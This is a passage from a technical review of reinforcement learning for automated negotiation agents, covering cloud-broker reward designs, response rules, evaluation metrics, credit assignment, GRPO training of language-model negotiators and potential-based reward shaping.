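| 2 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.76 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 3.61 | 6.00 |

The 2015 model has no discount factor, which is equivalent to setting γ to 1. A broker that maximises total reward can therefore earn more from a long negotiation that fails than from a quick agreement. For example, three counter-offers followed by a break-off earn 1.5, while an immediate acceptance earns 1.

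The risk of a break-off reduces the incentive to stall but doesn't remove it. Suppose the broker could accept the provider's current offer for a reward of 1. If it counters instead, the provider makes another counter-offer with probability c and otherwise breaks off. Countering once and accepting on the next turn is worth c × (0.5 + γ). With γ = 1, this beats accepting now if c is above two thirds, so the broker would stall even with a 30% chance of losing the deal.

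If only the immediate reward counts, the broker has no reason to stall. The opening at 60 is worth 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.50 and the opening at 80 is worth 0.75, so the broker opens at 80. But a broker that ignores later rewards doesn't need a tree. Suppose the provider accepts one offer half the time and otherwise ends the negotiation, but always answers another with a counter-offer. The broker would score both offers at 0.5, even if the counter-offer nearly always leads to a deal.

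It is unclear which version Rajavel and Thangarathinam intended. They describe the goal as maximising the *total* expected reward, but then define R as the expected *immediate* reward. Their formula for R matches neither description, because it adds up rewards over every starting state as well as every next state. An immediate reward would cover only the current state, and a total for the whole negotiation would weight each later state by the chance of reaching it.

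Setting the reward for a counter-offer to zero would fix the problem and make the reward terminal. The 0.5 acts as reward shaping, and here it changes which policy is best.

### Planning with known probabilities

Solving the tree required the provider's reply probabilities. An agent that starts with these probabilities and calculates its best decisions from them is planning, whereas a learning agent improves its estimates or its policy through experience.

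*A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (2024) describes an agent that plans its bids using an assumed probability that the opponent will accept each possible bid. The agent receives its reservation value if the deadline passes without a deal. In one example, Bo can make a single bid about where to eat. An Italian restaurant has an expected utility of 0.20 and a fast-food place 0.27, so Bo proposes fast food. With several bids available, Bo can choose the whole sequence before the negotiation starts, because the acceptance probabilities stay the same throughout. A tree is more flexible because the agent can plan a different next move for each reply.

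Rajavel and Thangarathinam's model is also a planning model, although Pittl and colleagues describe the method as a reinforcement approach. Rajavel and Thangarathinam say that the broker bases its decisions on past negotiation states, but they don't specify how to estimate the probabilities from H or how to change the policy after a reward. If the probabilities are wrong, the formulas don't correct them, however many negotiations the broker completes.

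Guy, Homolová and Gaj (2022), in *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game*, include the missing step. In their game, two players repeatedly and simultaneously claim shares of a sum of money. If the claims fit within the total, each player receives what it claimed, and otherwise both get nothing. A player usually doesn't know how its opponent will respond, so it counts how often each next state has followed each combination of state and action. The estimated probability is

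p(s′ | s, a) = count of (s, a, s′) ÷ count of all transitions from (s, a)

The counts start above zero to represent the player's initial beliefs. The player then finds the best policy by dynamic programming, the same backward calculation as in the example, but with estimated probabilities instead of known ones.

The broker could learn in the same way. Suppose it starts with a count of 1 for each of the three replies to an opening of 60, so it estimates the probability of each at one third. In the next ten negotiations that it opens at 60, the provider accepts once, counters eight times and breaks off once. The counts become 2, 9 and 2, and the estimates become 0.15, 0.69 and 0.15. After a hundred negotiations with replies in the same proportions, the estimates would be 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11, close to the true values. The broker would solve the tree again as its estimates changed. It would also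 have to try both openings, because it can't learn how providers respond to 60 by offering 80.

Counting works only for small trees. In Rajavel and Thangarathinam's formula, the probability of each final outcome depends on every decision in the negotiation. Suppose the broker has only two choices each turn and all of the provider's counter-offers count as the same reply. A ten-round tree already has 2,046 decision branches, each with its own reply probabilities. With 50 rounds, the shortest deadline in their experiments, the tree would have about 2 × 10¹⁵ branches. To gather useful counts, a designer would have to merge branches that lead to similar situations, for example by keeping only the round number and the latest two offers.

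### The printed response rule

Rajavel and Thangarathinam also give a rule for choosing among the three responses. The agent compares the offer it has received with the counter-offer it would make next. In the copy of the paper archived at PubMed Central, the rule is:

- accept if U(own next offer) ≥ U(offer received)
- reject if U(own next offer) < U(offer received)
- make a counter-offer otherwise

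One of the first two conditions is always true, so the agent never makes a counter-offer. The comparison also appears to be reversed, because an agent should accept when the offer it has received is better than the one it was about to make, as in Dastjerdi and Buyya's rule. The table compares the two rules for an agent whose own next offer has a utility of 0.70 and whose deadline hasn't passed.

| Utility of the offer received | Dastjerdi and Buyya's rule | Printed 2015 rule |
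|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Counter-offer | Accept |
| 0.70 | Counter-offer | Accept |
| 0.80 | Accept | Reject |

An agent that followed the printed rule would accept poor offers and reject good ones. In this model, a rejection leads to a break-off.

The direction makes sense for a buyer if U isn't a utility in the usual sense. Rajavel and Thangarathinam calculate U as a weighted sum of the attributes' values, without first converting those values into scores. Pittl and colleagues note that the paper specifies neither the range of the utility functions nor the sum of the weights. If U is the price, a buyer following the rule accepts when its own next offer would be at least as high as the provider's price. But the rule would be wrong for the seller, and this reading would conflict with Rajavel and Thangarathinam's statement that negotiators want offers with high utility. Even on this reading,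 the rule leaves no case for a counter-offer.

A typesetting error in the archived copy is a less likely explanation because a later paper by Rajavel, Komarasamy and colleagues, *Cognitive Fuzzy-Based Behavioral Learning System for Augmenting the Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation*, again uses "greater than or equal to", "less than" and "otherwise". Its broker accepts the provider's offer if it is worth at least as much to the broker as to the provider, and rejects it if it is worth less. This again leaves no room for a counter-offer, and it requires the broker to know the provider's utility, which is normally private.

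A working rule needs a range of offers that are neither good enough to accept nor bad enough to end the talks. The agent must decide what to propose in response to these offers. Pittl and colleagues list the 2015 paper among those that give no method for generating counter-offers. The tree may therefore recommend a counter-offer without determining its price or other terms.

### The test against similarity matching

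Rajavel and Thangarathinam tested the broker in simulated markets with 5, 10 and 15 pairs of broker and provider agents. They compared it with four methods of the kind they had criticised, which match similar negotiators before the main talks begin but differ in how they measure similarity. The success rate is the deal rate, and communication overhead measures the number of messages between the agents.

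| Measure | Distance similarity | Binary similarity | Context-dependent similarity | Fuzzy similarity | Markov tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, 5 pairs | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Success rate, 10 pairs | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Success rate, 15 pairs | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Overhead, 5 pairs | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.085 | 0.068 | 0.010 |
| Overhead, 10 pairs | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.358 | 0.315 | 0.112 |
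| Overhead, 15 pairs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.806 | 0.677 | 0.275 |

Rajavel and Thangarathinam report average improvements of 30% in success rate and 31.92% in overhead. These figures are differences between the tree's average score and the average of all four baselines. The tree's success rate was 18 to 21 percentage points higher than that of fuzzy similarity, the best baseline. Its overhead was 85%, 64% and 59% lower in the three groups, so it saved a larger share of messages than the reported 31.92%.

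The authors describe all these results as normalised. The highest overhead is exactly 1, which suggests that they divided by the maximum. If they did the same with the success rates, 1.00 would mean the highest rate observed, which might be below 100%.

The settings also made a deal possible in every negotiation. The brokers were buyers with reservation prices between 200 and 250, and the providers were sellers with reservation prices between 10 and 60, so the zone of possible agreement on price was at least 140 wide. The ranges for time slots overlapped by at least 240. The test therefore couldn't show whether the method can detect when no deal is worth having.

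A perfect success rate still required the agents to concede quickly enough. In later experiments by Rajavel, Komarasamy and colleagues with the same price ranges, pairs of agents that conceded linearly never agreed in 50 or 100 rounds and always agreed in 200 or 500. But the 2015 test didn't include a broker with an ordinary utility threshold or a faster concession schedule, so we can't tell from it whether the tree was responsible. The similarity methods may also have lost deals simply because they dropped pairs after the trial round.

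The low overhead is evidence against stalling. A broker that maximised the undiscounted sum of rewards should have prolonged the talks to collect more counter-offers, but this one used the fewest messages. Rajavel and Thangarathinam attribute this to its early commitments to agreements. The broker may have maximised the immediate reward instead, or the program may have followed the response rule as printed, under which a buyer accepts any offer worse than its own next proposal. Such a buyer would usually accept the provider's opening price, which would also produce many deals and few messages.

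The results table omits the utility of the agreed terms, which would help to distinguish a skilful broker from an overly generous one. If a buyer would pay up to 200 and a provider would accept 60, deals at 60 and at 200 count as the same success, even though the buyer gets the whole gain of 140 in the first and none of it in the second.

Later work shows that systems with the same success rate can have very different utilities. Rajavel, Krishnasamy and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud-enabled e-commerce negotiation framework using bayesian-based adaptive probabilistic trust management model*, report both measures, again with the same price ranges. Their broker ranks providers by how trustworthy they have been. With 200 rounds, all four systems they compared had a success rate of 1, but their utilities ranged from 0.557 to 1. The utilities are hard to interpret, though, because with 50 rounds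 three of the systems reached no agreements and still had utilities between 0.163 and 0.519. The figures therefore can't simply measure the value of agreed terms.

Rajavel and Thangarathinam limit the 2015 method to opponents whose behaviour is "soft". They suggest combining it with fuzzy logic and cognitive theory when the behaviour is uncertain. In the two-round example, a tougher provider might accept an opening of 80 only 10% of the time, counter 30% of the time and otherwise break off. Even if it still accepted a last offer of 95 with probability 0.90, the chance of a deal would fall from 87% to 37%, but a broker with fixed probabilities would still calculate 87%.

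## Learning which negotiation behaviour to use

The tree grew so large because the broker chose a new response at every turn. A designer can reduce the number of choices by writing a few negotiation behaviours in advance, such as conceding early or holding out, and having the agent learn only which one to use. The chosen behaviour then determines the agent's next offers. Rajavel and Thangarathinam (2017) built a later version of their cloud broker on this idea in *ADSLANF*, short for "automated dynamic SLA negotiation framework", where an SLA is a service level agreement.

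### Degrees of sacrifice

The broker learns how much to "sacrifice" in a proposal. Rajavel and Thangarathinam explain sacrifice as a reduction, so a degree of sacrifice is a concession level. They call the method bulk negotiation behavioural learning and list "bulk proposal negotiation" as a keyword, which suggests that the broker can send several proposals together. The method aims to prevent break-offs and reach agreement in fewer rounds.

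According to Pittl and colleagues, the broker chooses its behaviour from the negotiation history, and an action is a generic behaviour, such as a setting that controls how the broker concedes. In Faratin and colleagues' formula, for example, the actions might be β = 5 and β = 0.2. Pittl and colleagues do not specify which parts of the history matter. They also list the method for generating counter-offers as unknown, so it is unclear how a degree of sacrifice becomes a particular price and time slot.

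Pittl and colleagues describe a high reward if the negotiation ends in agreement and no reward otherwise. This description does not include the 0.5 for each counter-proposal that gave the 2015 broker a reason to stall. But they left the 0.5 out of their description of the 2015 reward, so they may have simplified this one too.

The broker could have learned from the quality of its deals, since it already calculates each offer's utility as a weighted sum. This sum has no floor for barely acceptable deals, so the worst acceptable deal has a utility of 0 but would still earn the full reward.

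### A table of behaviour values

Suppose a buyer's broker with a budget of 100 can be conciliatory, linear or conservative, as Rajavel and colleagues define these terms in their 2022 paper on a fuzzy negotiation system. A conciliatory broker makes most of its concessions early, a linear one concedes at a steady rate, and a conservative one makes most of its concessions late. The conciliatory and conservative behaviours resemble Faratin and colleagues' Conceder and Boulware tactics, respectively.

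After two opening offers, the broker checks whether the provider has lowered its price. It then picks a behaviour and keeps it to the end. Some providers break off if the broker moves too slowly. A deal earns 1 and no deal earns 0, and the broker estimates the value of a behaviour by averaging the rewards that followed it. After ten attempts with each combination, its records might look like this:

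| Provider so far | Behaviour | Deals in 10 attempts | Value estimate | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has lowered its price | Conciliatory | 9 | 0.90 | 90 |
| Has lowered its price | Linear | 8 | 0.80 | 80 |
| Has lowered its price | Conservative | 6 | 0.60 | 65 |
| Hasn't moved | Conciliatory | 7 | 0.70 | 95 |
| Hasn't moved | Linear | 4 | 0.40 | 92 |
| Hasn't moved | Conservative | 1 | 0.10 | 90 |

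The conciliatory behaviour has the highest value in both situations, so the broker uses it with every provider. Price doesn't affect this choice, because the reward for a deal is 1 at any price. If the broker had paid its whole budget in all nine deals it reached through this behaviour with the first kind of provider, the behaviour's estimated value there would still be 0.90.

The history has no effect on the choice either, although it would matter to a buyer who wanted to save money. If a failed negotiation counts as a saving of zero, the conservative behaviour saves an average of 0.6 × 35 = 21 per negotiation with a provider that has lowered its price, and the conciliatory one saves 9. With a provider that hasn't moved, the conservative behaviour saves 1 and the conciliatory one 3.5. The broker observed enough to distinguish the two situations, but treating them differently would not have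 increased its reward.

New results can change the ranking. If the conciliatory behaviour fails the next time it is used with a provider that has lowered its price, its estimate falls to 9/11, or 0.82. A second failure lowers it to 0.75, and the linear behaviour then ranks first.

Early bad luck can also mislead the broker. Suppose its first conciliatory attempt fails and its first linear attempt succeeds. Its estimates for the two behaviours are then 0 and 1. The linear average can never fall to 0, so a broker that always picks the behaviour with the highest estimate will never try being conciliatory again. To avoid this, it has to explore, for example by picking a behaviour at random in one negotiation out of ten.

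### What a short menu gains and loses

The broker had only six combinations of history type and behaviour to estimate, so it could try each one ten times in 60 negotiations. Bakker and colleagues use 50,000 states with three moves each, which requires 150,000 estimates. Much of the difference comes from reducing the history to two types, since both agents have three actions. Using behaviours also helps because one choice covers many turns. An agent that picks one of three moves on each of ten turns has 59,049 possible sequences to learn about, while the broker has three behaviours. The broker also makes no further decisions between its choice and the final reward.

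However, the broker can use only the behaviours on its list. All three concede according to time, so none of them makes one concession and then waits for the provider to match it. If a provider responds only to that approach, the broker will record low values for all three behaviours and choose the one with the highest. The low values don't show whether the provider is tough or the list lacks a suitable behaviour. The list also has no behaviour that concedes on the time slot but not on price.

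Letting the broker choose again halfway through would give it nine patterns instead of three, but the curves don't meet at the switch. The buyer in the earlier example opens at 50, has a limit of 100 and negotiates for ten rounds. With β = 5, it offers 93.5 in round 5. If it then switches to the conservative β = 0.2, the formula gives 53.9 for round 6, which takes back nearly everything it conceded. A designer could have the buyer repeat 93.5 until the new curve catches up, but that doesn't happen until the last round, so the buyer would concede nothing in rounds 6 to 9.

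An agent can also choose from a set of behaviours without learning from rewards. Pittl and colleagues describe work by Ilany and Gal, who concluded that no single strategy is best in every situation and used regression to select one from a predefined set. In AutoSLAM, another framework in the survey, a person writes the selection rules. One rule selects PriceMomentumStrategy when both minimum cost and minimum completion time matter. Like a learned table, such a rule maps situations to behaviours, but it doesn't change when negotiations fail.

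In one part of Renting's (2025) dissertation, a program generates a portfolio of negotiation strategies and a trained selector chooses among them. This approach relies less on patterns that a designer thought of, but the selector can still only choose strategies in the portfolio.

### Thresholds around the learner

An agent that earns the same reward for any agreement has no reason to turn down a bad one. ADSLANF extends a 2016 system by the same two researchers that restricted when the learner could act. As Pittl and colleagues describe that system, two utility thresholds determine when to accept and when to break off, and a behavioural learning system produces the counter-offers in between. For example, with thresholds of 0.40 and 0.70, the learner would counter an offer worth 0.55 but not one worth 0.30 or 0.75.

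The 2016 learner uses a base of probabilistic rules, and Pittl and colleagues don't report a reward for it. But the design would work equally well with a learner trained on rewards, and the thresholds would then prevent some of the bad deals that the reward permits.

The thresholds wouldn't prevent all poor agreements, because they control what the agent accepts and not what it proposes. Suppose the agent refuses an offer worth 0.65, just under its upper threshold. Its learner then picks a conciliatory behaviour and proposes terms worth 0.50. If the provider agrees, the agent ends up with less than it has just refused.

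The 2016 thresholds could avoid this mistake because they can move with the utilities of the offers the agent sends or receives. If the upper threshold followed the agent's own planned offer, the agent would accept an offer worth 0.65 rather than propose one worth 0.50. But each concession would then also lower the standard for acceptance, and a learner rewarded for agreement could lower it as far as the concession formula allows.

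The lower threshold instead risks ending a negotiation too early. The steady seller in the earlier example made offers worth 0, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 to the buyer. A fixed lower threshold of 0.10 would end that negotiation after the first offer, before the learner had acted. The 2015 paper criticised similarity matching for the same kind of loss.

The 2016 system uses the same three behaviours, with a setting π in place of β. In their survey, Pittl and colleagues give the conciliatory setting as π = 1/n. If n is 5, π is 0.2 and the agent concedes late, which is the opposite of the 2022 paper's definition. The survey's threshold formula has a similar error, with a condition for breaking off that contradicts the text, so π = 1/n may be a copying error. A mislabelled behaviour wouldn't harm the learner, because its estimates depend on results, but it would mislead a reader who took the word "conciliatory"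 in the table literally.

### Characters in a training game

Research on learning a negotiating style began well before these brokers. *Reinforcement Q-Learning and Neural Networks to Acquire Negotiation Behaviors* (Chohra, Madani and Kanzari, 2008) describes negotiators with conciliatory, neutral and aggressive characters. They learned their behaviours through Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state from experience, and through neural networks trained on examples.

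The work was part of a project to teach people to negotiate. *SISINE* describes the project's platform, an online role-playing game funded by the European Union's Leonardo programme, and reports first results on whether computer-controlled players could take part. In a training game, an aggressive player that often causes talks to collapse may be what a trainee needs to practise against, even though a cloud customer would have no use for a broker that keeps losing deals.

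Chohra and colleagues treat the characters as a psychological aspect of the negotiator's personality, which is different from a concession schedule. An agent can be friendly and concede nothing, or be hostile and concede a lot. Their approach also tracks an escalation level, a scale of stages from agreement to interruption. A rising level could warn a broker that the other side is about to leave, which the broker could miss if it looked only at prices.

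*Negotiation Strategies with Incomplete Information and Social and Cognitive System* (Chohra, Bahrammirzaee and Madani, 2018) later combined the three characters with a basic buying strategy for negotiating with people or other agents. The resulting agent is closer to the cloud designs because it has both a character and a method for making purchases.

### Fuzzy rules and trust rankings

The 2022 version of the cloud broker, by Rajavel and colleagues, uses fuzzy logic and no longer learns which behaviour earns the most reward. In fuzzy logic, a statement such as "the price is low" can be partly true. The broker estimates how cooperative a provider is from three quantities: how close the best offer is compared with the offers of other providers, how likely a break-off seems, and how interested the provider is. If the closest offer is 10 away and the others are 25 away on average, the first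 quantity is 1 − 10/25 = 0.60. The broker then chooses its response using rules of the form "if the price is low and the time slot is early, then make this offer".

The formula for the provider's interest is

V = 1 / (1 + e^(v_best/2 − v))

where v is the current valuation and v_best the highest. Rajavel and colleagues interpret 1 as strong interest and 0 as opposing interests. If valuations run from 0 to 1 and the highest is 1, however, V only ranges from 0.38 to 0.62, so it can't reach either end of the scale.

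The 2022 model includes probabilities of moving between states but no reward, so a successful deal doesn't make any response more likely next time. The experiments still use linear, conciliatory and conservative conceding as strategies for the providers and as alternatives for the customer's side.

Rajavel and colleagues describe the trust-based broker of 2025 as an enhanced model of ADSLANF. The broker uses experience to decide which providers to deal with, ranking them by their rates of success, cooperation and honesty and giving priority to the trusted ones. The success rate works much like an agreement-only reward, since an agreement at a high price raises it as much as one at a low price.

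### What the evaluations measured

Rajavel and Thangarathinam report that ADSLANF reduces negotiation rounds, total negotiation time and communication overhead, and raises utility and the success rate. A broker that accepted every opening offer would do well on all of these measures except utility, which the 2015 results did not include.

Even average utility can rise while deals get worse if failed negotiations count as zero. A broker that reaches deals worth 0.60 in half its negotiations averages 0.30. If it starts conceding more and reaches deals worth 0.40 in 90% of negotiations, its average rises to 0.36, although each deal is worth a third less. Reporting the utility of completed deals separately would reveal this drop. None of the five measures shows whether the broker was right to break off a negotiation.

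In the 2022 experiments, Rajavel and colleagues calculate the success rate by dividing the number of agents that reached agreement, counting both sides, by the total number of agents involved. If one broker negotiates with five providers and signs with one, the rate is 2/6, or 33%, even though the customer has its contract.

The deadlines also affect which behaviour looks best. The linear pairs that never agreed within 100 rounds probably conceded at a fixed pace per round, regardless of the deadline. Their price ranges overlapped widely, so they would have met about halfway through if they had conceded all the way to their reservation prices by the deadline. If so, a short deadline penalises slow conceding whatever the opponent is like, and a learner rewarded for agreement would favour conciliatory behaviour for that reason alone.

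Rajavel and colleagues report that in the 2022 tests, the fuzzy broker achieved higher utility and a higher success rate than simple linear, conciliatory and conservative concession strategies. But the fuzzy broker doesn't learn from rewards, so its advantage isn't evidence that a reward helps an agent choose among behaviours. Testing that would require comparing a reward learner with an agent that always uses the single best behaviour. In the worked table, an agent that was always conciliatory would reach as many deals as the learner.

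## Learning when the reward comes only at the end

A broker that picks one behaviour for the rest of a negotiation can attribute its reward to that choice, but an agent that chooses a response on every turn has to work out which choices contributed to the deal. This problem is called credit assignment. Some learning methods pass value back from each move to the one before it, while others give every move the same credit.

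### Passing value back one move at a time

In Q-learning, which Chohra and colleagues used for their negotiating characters, the estimate Q(s, a) is the return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as it can afterwards. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard update after each move:

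Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward for the move, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is the highest current estimate among the actions available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence.

Suppose a buyer makes one move in each of three rounds. The third move leads to a deal worth 1, and the first two earn nothing. All estimates start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The buyer makes the same moves and gets the same replies in every negotiation.

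In the first negotiation, the opening move and the second move each lead to a round whose estimates are all 0, so their estimates stay at 0. Only the third move's estimate changes, to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. In the second negotiation, the second move leads to a round with an estimate of 0.5, so its estimate rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The opening move's estimate first changes in the third negotiation, to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.101.

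| After negotiation | Opening move | Second move | Third move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.450 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| 10 | 0.766 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| Limit | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1.000 |

The opening move's estimate rises in the third negotiation before the buyer knows the outcome, because the update uses the stored estimate for the second round. If the talks then failed with a reward of 0, only the third move's estimate would fall, from 0.750 to 0.375. A late blunder therefore doesn't immediately lower the estimate for a good opening, and it never will if the buyer has a better third move available, because the update uses the highest estimate in the next state.

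In a negotiation with ten moves, the opening's estimate would stay at 0 until the tenth successful negotiation. It would probably take longer with the 50,000 states that Bakker and colleagues use, because the buyer is unlikely to keep returning to the same ones. A learner can speed this up by storing the whole negotiation and updating the estimates from the last move to the first. The opening's estimate then reaches 0.101 after one deal.

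### Crediting the whole negotiation

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's probabilities directly. In the simplest version, the agent waits until the negotiation ends and compares its return G with a baseline b, such as its average return so far. It then changes the policy in proportion to

(G − b) × Σ ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability of the action it took and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes that action more likely. The sum covers every move in the negotiation. All of them share the factor G − b, so the opening offer gets as much credit for the first deal as the move that closed it.

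The disadvantage is that bad moves get the same credit as good ones in the same negotiation. A buyer that opens badly and still gets a deal will open badly more often, until the results of enough other negotiations correct the mistake. Suppose one opening leads to a deal 60% of the time and another 40%, and the baseline is 0.5. The better opening gets a credit of +0.5 or −0.5 each time, averaging +0.1. The buyer would need to use it about 100 times before the average credit was two standard errors above zero.

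Actor-critic methods combine the two approaches. The agent has a critic, which learns to estimate values, and an actor, which uses these estimates to adjust the policy.

### Comparing negotiations in groups

Researchers who train language models to negotiate have turned to group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method whose baseline is the average of several attempts at the same task. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, use it to train two models from the Qwen3 family to haggle over the price of an item. For each item and pair of reservation prices, the model negotiates eight times against GPT-4.1. Each negotiation then receives an advantage:

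A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation + 0.0001)

The eight negotiations share the same item and limits, so the model isn't penalised for drawing an item on which there is little to gain.

If the reward is 1 for a deal and 0 otherwise, and two of the eight negotiations end in a deal, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each deal then has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. A single deal among seven failures would have an advantage of 2.65.

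A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The update applies the negotiation's one advantage to every token, so after a successful negotiation, the greeting, the winning offer and any careless concession all become more likely. Tabacof and Joglekar train their sellers with a similar method and leave the buyer's tokens out of the update because the seller didn't choose them.

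If all eight negotiations earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Under an agreement-only reward, this happens whenever all eight fail or all eight succeed. If each negotiation independently ends in a deal with probability p, the chances are

P(all fail) = (1 − p)⁸

P(all succeed) = p⁸

| Deal rate | All eight fail | All eight succeed | Mixed results |
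|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | ≈0% | 8% |
| 5% | 66% | ≈0% | 34% |
| 20% | 17% | ≈0% | 83% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% |
| 80% | ≈0% | 17% | 83% |
| 95% | ≈0% | 66% | 34% |

A beginner that reaches a deal in 5% of its negotiations and an expert that reaches one in 95% both learn nothing from about two thirds of their groups. Larger groups help. With 32 negotiations in each group and a 5% deal rate, only 19% of groups would end without a single deal, but each group would take four times as much computation.

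The true share of uninformative groups may be higher, because some items are easier to agree on than others. If half the items always led to a deal and the other half never did, the overall deal rate would be 50%, but no group would have mixed results.

For current language models, the greater problem may be that every attempt succeeds. Before any training, the four sellers that Tabacof and Joglekar tested reached agreement in 93.9%, 99.7%, 100% and 100% of negotiations. With groups of eight negotiations and an agreement-only reward, the first seller would have learned nothing from about 60% of its groups, because all eight negotiations would have earned the same reward. The other sellers would have learned almost nothing. The actual reward depended on the terms, so the sellers could still learn from differences between good and poor deals.

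### Rewards for individual actions and valid messages

An agent that rarely reaches a deal can learn faster if it also earns rewards before the negotiation ends. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Concurrent Bilateral Negotiation*, Bagga, Paoletti and colleagues (2020) reward a buyer after every action as it negotiates with several sellers at once over a second-hand laptop. The buyer earns the utility of any agreement and −1 for no deal. When it makes a counter-offer no higher than the lowest price the sellers have offered, it earns the utility it would get if a seller accepted. It earns −1 if the counter-offer is higher than all of their prices.

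Suppose the buyer starts at 300, will pay up to 500, and has offers of 450 and 480 from two sellers. Ignoring an adjustment for time, a counter-offer of 320 earns a reward of 0.9, one of 440 earns 0.3, and one of 490 earns −1. The penalty discourages the obvious mistake of offering 490 when the buyer could accept 450. But the buyer gets a higher reward for offering 320 than 440, even if no seller would ever accept 320.

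The buyer can also collect these rewards repeatedly. Without discounting, five counter-offers of 320 followed by a break-off earn 3.5, while an immediate agreement at 400 earns 0.5. The Markov-tree broker had the same incentive to stall because it received 0.5 for each counter-proposal. The time adjustment strengthens this incentive. Bagga and colleagues intended it to discourage delay, but the printed formula multiplies utility by (t/deadline)^0.6, which rises from 0.66 halfway through to 1 at the deadline.

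Bergemann and colleagues reward valid messages instead. Their model makes offers by writing short pieces of code, so a beginner can fail simply because the simulator can't read its offers. The reward has four parts:

| What the model is scored on | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Share of messages that contain a valid command | 0.5 |
| Share of those commands that run | 0.5 |
| Consistency with earlier refusals | 0.5 |
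| Surplus share, or 0 without a deal | 1.0 |

To get full marks for consistency, the model must not accept a worse deal than one it refused earlier, or propose terms worse than those its opponent has already rejected.

The first two parts let the model learn from a group in which every negotiation fails. Suppose one of the eight negotiations loses 0.05 for a faulty message and the rewards are otherwise equal. Its advantage is about −2.6, almost the same as for one failure alongside seven deals under an agreement-only reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so even a tiny difference has a large effect when nothing else varies. The model should quickly learn to write valid messages, but these parts of the reward will then be the same in every negotiation and no longer help it find a deal.

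### Starting from examples

In a supervised warm start, the agent first learns to imitate recorded negotiations, which gives it some competence before it earns any rewards. Bergemann and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, another language model, negotiate against itself, and trained the Qwen3 models on a filtered set of those negotiations. Each negotiation typically had five to ten turns and provided one training example per turn, with the conversation so far as the input and the next message as the answer to copy.

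Bagga and colleagues trained their buyer to copy two established strategies in simulated markets and then improved it with reinforcement learning. The final buyer outperformed both strategies. It had both a warm start from copying and a reward for every action, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

A warm start by imitation can lower the deal rate. In one of Bergemann and colleagues' tests, it reduced the larger model's deal rate as a seller from 97.3% to 49.3%. With an agreement-only reward, GRPO would have had more groups to learn from after that drop, because it gets no signal from a group whose outcomes are all the same. About 80% of groups of eight would all reach deals at the higher rate, while fewer than 1% would have uniform outcomes at the lower one.

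### Playing a reply out to the end

Simulating the rest of a negotiation can give a single reply its own score without a rule for judging it. Yu, Lee and Feng (2026), in *STRETCH the Boundaries*, train a language model to buy second-hand goods from a seller played by GPT-4o-mini. For each reply the buyer might send, they simulate several continuations of the conversation. The reply's reward is proportional to the number of continuations that end in a deal within the buyer's target budget.

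If one reply leads to such a deal in six of eight continuations and another in two, their rewards might be 0.75 and 0.25. These figures estimate each reply's value given how the buyer currently plays. Even an opening offer gets its own score immediately, but the method requires a lot of computation. With five buyer turns, eight possible replies on each and eight continuations per reply, the program would have to simulate 320 endings.

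Yu and colleagues also try to keep the buyer's success rate away from 0% and 100%. The same model alternates between bargaining and setting the targets it must meet, such as a price of 130 with free delivery. To score a target, a frozen copy of the model attempts it eight times. If the copy succeeds with frequency p, the target earns

(p × (1 − p))^α

where α here controls how sharply the reward peaks. The reward is highest at p = 0.5, which is also where a group of eight is most likely to have mixed results.

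Buyers trained on targets with a success rate of about 50% later reached agreement in 79% of test negotiations, compared with 73% for easier targets (80% success rate) and 66% for harder ones (20% success rate). Uniform groups are equally common at 20% and 80%, so they can't explain why the harder targets did worse than the easier ones. Yu and colleagues point out that hard targets produce fewer successful conversations, which their method relies on because it also trains the model to imitate them. Without that imitation step, the buyer reached agreement in only 47% of tests.

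Before training, the same model had reached agreement in 33% of tests. But none of the comparisons removes only the simulated continuations, so we can't tell how much they contributed to the improvement. GPT-4o-mini also plays the seller and helps judge the results, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the buyer may have partly adapted to that model's habits. A reply that works on an unusually generous simulated seller could earn a high score and then fail with a real seller.

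### Shaping that preserves the best policy

Extra rewards can change what an agent is trying to do. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an experiment in which a learner received rewards for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but no penalty for riding away from it, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of reward shaping that avoids this problem. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that represents how promising each state looks. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

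F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that the same policies are optimal with and without these extra rewards. They also proved that adding any other kind of reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the task.

The theorem works because the potentials cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the sum of the discounted extra rewards over T moves:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

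When the extra rewards are added up, every potential between the first and the last cancels out, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The agent can't change the starting potential Φ(s₀), so if the final potential is zero, the extra rewards add the same amount to every policy's return and don't change how the policies rank.

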